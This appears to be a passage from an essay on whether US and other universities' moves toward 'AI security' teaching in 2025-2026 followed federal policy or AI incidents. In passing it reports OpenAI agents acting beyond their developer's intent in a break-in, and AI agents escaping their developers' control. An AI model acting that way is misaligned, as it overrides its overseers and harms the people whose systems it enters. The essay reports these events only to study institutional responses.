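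On December 1, Britain's AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run, which an earlier OpenAI model had never done. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. In April, Mythos had become the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). The institute had switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what the public versions will do. It came too late to explain almost anything universities did in 2026, but it makes AI security harder to dismiss as a fashion.

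These events involve both security and safety. Mythos and the British test concern how somebody could use a capable model against other people's computers, which is ordinary cybersecurity. The Hugging Face break-in had no outside attacker. Under the Ohio State definitions, one could call it a security problem for Hugging Face and a safety problem for OpenAI, whose agents did something the company had not intended. If incidents moved universities, interest in both safety and security should therefore have grown, whereas federal policy should have made "security" grow at the expense of "safety".

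### What universities taught, and what they were answering

Most of the public evidence about how universities responded concerns teaching. Courses are a poor proxy for research, but their dates are published, and universities usually have to explain why students should take them.

AI cybersecurity programmes, from undergraduate classes to professional certificates, were appearing across the United States by October 2026, according to *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* (Geller, 2026), an article in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Geller wrote that colleges were responding to demand for workers who can protect companies' and governments' AI systems, and that the hacking incidents had "further underscored" the need. That wording suggests the incidents strengthened a trend that had already begun, although the headline could be read as saying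 they started it.

A month later, in *Cybersecurity education in the AI era*, Geller called AI security a popular new university subject, though still less widely taught than traditional cybersecurity or general AI. Many of the weaknesses that AI exploits are old, so the basics colleges have taught for years remain useful. A separate course is therefore easiest to justify for problems specific to AI, such as prompt injection.

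Some of the new teaching is about protecting AI, and some is about using AI for security. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a course in which students apply generative AI to security tasks that people used to do by hand. Colorado State University's *CIS 340* teaches business students how AI helps both companies and the attackers trying to break into them. Neither course has much to do with what robustness groups study. Chalmers' *AISec*, a doctoral course in Sweden with at most 20 places, covers both protecting AI and using it for security. Staff at Towson University in Maryland held workshops to plan teaching in "secure AI" as well as "AI for cybersecurity" (Towson University's *Building a cyber AI workforce*).

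The course closest to robustness research is Northeastern University's CY 4100, "AI Security and Privacy". Its students read papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection. One class covered "LLM safety alignment", with readings on how developers train language models using human feedback and written principles, and the next covered defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Students need to know something about a model's training to understand how a jailbreak defeats it, so the course taught alignment under the heading of security. Yao Li's graduate course combined a new name with an old one, "AI security and trustworthy machine learning".

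Other universities set up new colleges or research centres. More than 3,000 students enrolled in the University of South Florida's new college of AI and cybersecurity, according to TechSpot's *Move over, computer science*. New York State and donors funded a research centre at Binghamton University to study the "safety, security, and transparency" of AI (SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026)). The University of Hong Kong is starting a Centre for AI and Cybersecurity Research with the Global Cybersecurity Alliance (gHale's *Center for AI and Cybersecurity Research Launching* (2026)). At a smaller scale, George Washington University's *AI in Cybersecurity Education* lists Shi Feng, who researches AI safety and alignment, among the faculty of a summer institute for people who teach cybersecurity.

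Of these universities and a few others with similar courses, only one clearly named a 2026 event as its reason. ECPI University's *What Claude Mythos Means for Cybersecurity Education in the AI Age* argues that cybersecurity teaching must change because of models like Mythos. It is a promotional blog post, and ECPI has an interest in making this argument because it recruits cybersecurity students. Still, the post is direct evidence that at least one university thought the event would persuade applicants.

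Departments also had a financial reason to move toward security, separate from federal policy and Mythos. Fortune (2026), citing National Student Clearinghouse figures, reported that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information sciences at four-year institutions fell by 8.4% in the year to spring 2026, and that graduate enrolment had already fallen by 14% in the year to fall 2025. A department losing students might add "AI" and "security" to its course titles to attract students who expect those subjects to lead to jobs.

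Cybersecurity seems to attract students. The College Board expected 15,000 to 16,000 American high-school students to take its new college-level Advanced Placement course in cybersecurity in the first year, and more than 20,000 enrolled. Radcliffe (2026), in *Why 20,000 US students are turning to cybersecurity class as attacks mount*, quotes the College Board's Ben Dougherty, who pointed to more than half a million job openings in the United States. AI-assisted attacks were among the concerns behind the course, but Dougherty talked mainly about careers. Some of these students will soon choose a university, and a department that wants them has good reason to advertise security regardless of what federal agencies prefer.

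### A timing test

Dates can rule out some of these explanations. Anything a university did between February 2025 and March 2026 may have been a response to the policy shift, but can't have been a response to Mythos or the Hugging Face break-in. Anything it did from April 2026 onward could be a response to either. A course that existed before February 2025 needs some other explanation.

| Date | Cases | Possible causes |
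|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Towson University's planning for "secure AI" (2024); the course in *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (January 2025) | Neither the policy shift nor the 2026 incidents |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | Northeastern University's course (fall 2025); South Florida's college (by December 2025); the New York centre's announcement (January 2026); Li's course (by February 2026); Chalmers' course (from March 2026) | The policy shift, but not the incidents |
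| April 2026 onward | ECPI University's post on Mythos; George Washington University's institute (summer 2026); the Hong Kong centre (December 2026); Colorado State University's course (planned for spring 2027) | Either |

Seven of the 11 cases came before Mythos, so the 2026 incidents didn't start the move toward security. But 11 cases are too few to establish how common any cause was among thousands of colleges. They are also just the ones with a usable date, and two are outside the United States.

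The test is also one-sided, because a syllabus from fall 2025 proves that a course existed by then, but not that it was new. *AI Majors Surge Nationwide, Reshaping the Future of Tech Education* (Shein, 2025) described South Florida's college as new in December 2025, but a university could hardly create a college for 3,000 students in ten months, so the planning probably began before Trump returned to office. Later courses raise the same problem. UCLA Extension offered a $595 online course on AI in cyber offence and defence in fall 2026, which belongs in the table only if it was new that year.

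New courses also take time to prepare. Suppose, for illustration, that a department needs nine months to get from a proposal to the first class. A new course starting in September 2025 would have been proposed in December 2024, before the policy shift, and one starting in September 2026 would have been proposed in December 2025, before Mythos. The earliest new course that could respond to Mythos would start in January 2027, and only Colorado State's course in the table qualifies. A professor can add a lecture on Mythos to an existing course in an afternoon, but many of the courses Geller saw in October were probably under way before the incidents.

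The Swedish course suggests that federal policy was not the cause either. Chalmers advertised it for March 2026, too early to be a response to Mythos, and a Swedish university has little reason to adopt an American agency's vocabulary. Its teachers cited the steep rise in the use of machine learning over the past decade and the cybersecurity problems that came with it. The many attacks against AI are reason enough to teach a course on them, even if the word "security" was also spreading in Europe, where Britain had changed its institute's name.

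Northeastern's reading list supports this milder version of the rival explanation. Of two 2023 papers on the list, one describes a general method of jailbreaking language models and the other a way to attack real products through prompt injection. Researchers were therefore treating AI as a security problem at least a year before the policy shift and about three years before Mythos. Policy could still be a reason for the course's title, but the professor had plenty of material without it.

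After April 2026, the effects of policy and AI incidents become very hard to separate, because federal policy was itself a response to AI's hacking abilities. Trump signed the order on voluntary model testing eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The tests are for models with advanced cyber abilities (Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). DARPA had launched AI Forge the day before the order. A professor who proposed a security project that summer might have been responding to DARPA, to Mythos, or to both.

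Comparing universities that depend little on federal money with others would give better evidence, but nobody appears to have done so. If both groups added AI security courses equally often after April 2026, the incidents would be a more likely cause than the policy shift.

### The return of "safety"

The term "safety" became more popular again in late 2026, which suggests that "security" had not simply replaced it. Geller's October article was about security courses, but its summary said that student interest in "AI safety" was surging. Students and colleges may have meant the same thing by the two words. Or students may have worried about what AI might do, while colleges offered them training for jobs that employers advertise as security.

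Students' worries about AI in general had grown. In research by the Global Undergraduate Awards, 55% of undergraduates named AI as a concern, up from 48% in 2025, which moved it from fifth to second among the issues surveyed (Kitson (2026), in *AI jumps to second-biggest concern for undergraduates around the world*). The figures cover students around the world and don't separate fear of losing a job to AI from fear of losing control of it.

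At the New York centre, the word "safety" returned without much change in the research. In January 2026, the governor called it an "independent AI research center" in a headline and used "safety" only in the text. The headline for the November launch included a promise that New York would lead the nation in "AI Science and Safety". Both headlines are on the centre's own list, Binghamton University's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research*. In *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*, an article in Columbia University's student newspaper, Keswani (2026) called the centre an "AI safety research center", although its official name contains neither "safety" nor "security".

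The centre's subjects include alignment, formal verification, hardware security, privacy and biosecurity, and more than 80 scientists will work on them from their home institutions, according to FingerLakes1's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Safety and security had both been part of its purpose since January. The incidents may have made "safety" a better word for a headline in November, but New York was also about to enforce its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. The centre's first $55 million came from donors and the state university system, so it had less reason than most to worry about which terms the federal government preferred. Incentives could still explain the wording of its publicity, since its own sponsor liked the word "safety".

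Washington had also become less hostile to AI safety. At its first meeting in October, the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force on AI, commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", which most researchers would have called safety. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported this along with a change in campaign money. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million but received no new donations in the third quarter, while funds that support AI safety had become a major force. In November the task force discussed national standards for reporting incidents (Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026)). The White House Accord also uses the word "safety", in the "safety teams" that six companies are to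 form.

It is unknown whether any university group has gone back to the name "AI safety". Very few could have, since most of the groups described earlier either never used the word "safety" or never dropped it. The students behind the one apparent switch, the Virginia AI Security Initiative, had not reversed it by late August 2026. But they were then inviting applications for an "Intro to AI Safety" fellowship, so they had not fully abandoned the term.

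If groups choose their names in response to federal policy, they should start returning to "safety" only after the accord of September 29, beginning with those that want money from the federal government or the companies that signed. If they respond to incidents instead, some should have returned from July onward, regardless of who funds them, and groups that study misbehaving agents should have returned before groups that study poisoned data. A group that returned to "safety" between the Hugging Face break-in and the accord would be especially informative, because it could not have been copying the White House.

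The new safety teams could make even this test harder to interpret. If the six companies hire graduates for jobs with "safety" in the title, universities will have a reason to put the word back into their courses. The change would look like a response to policy or the job market, even though the White House asked for the teams only after AI agents had begun escaping their developers' control.
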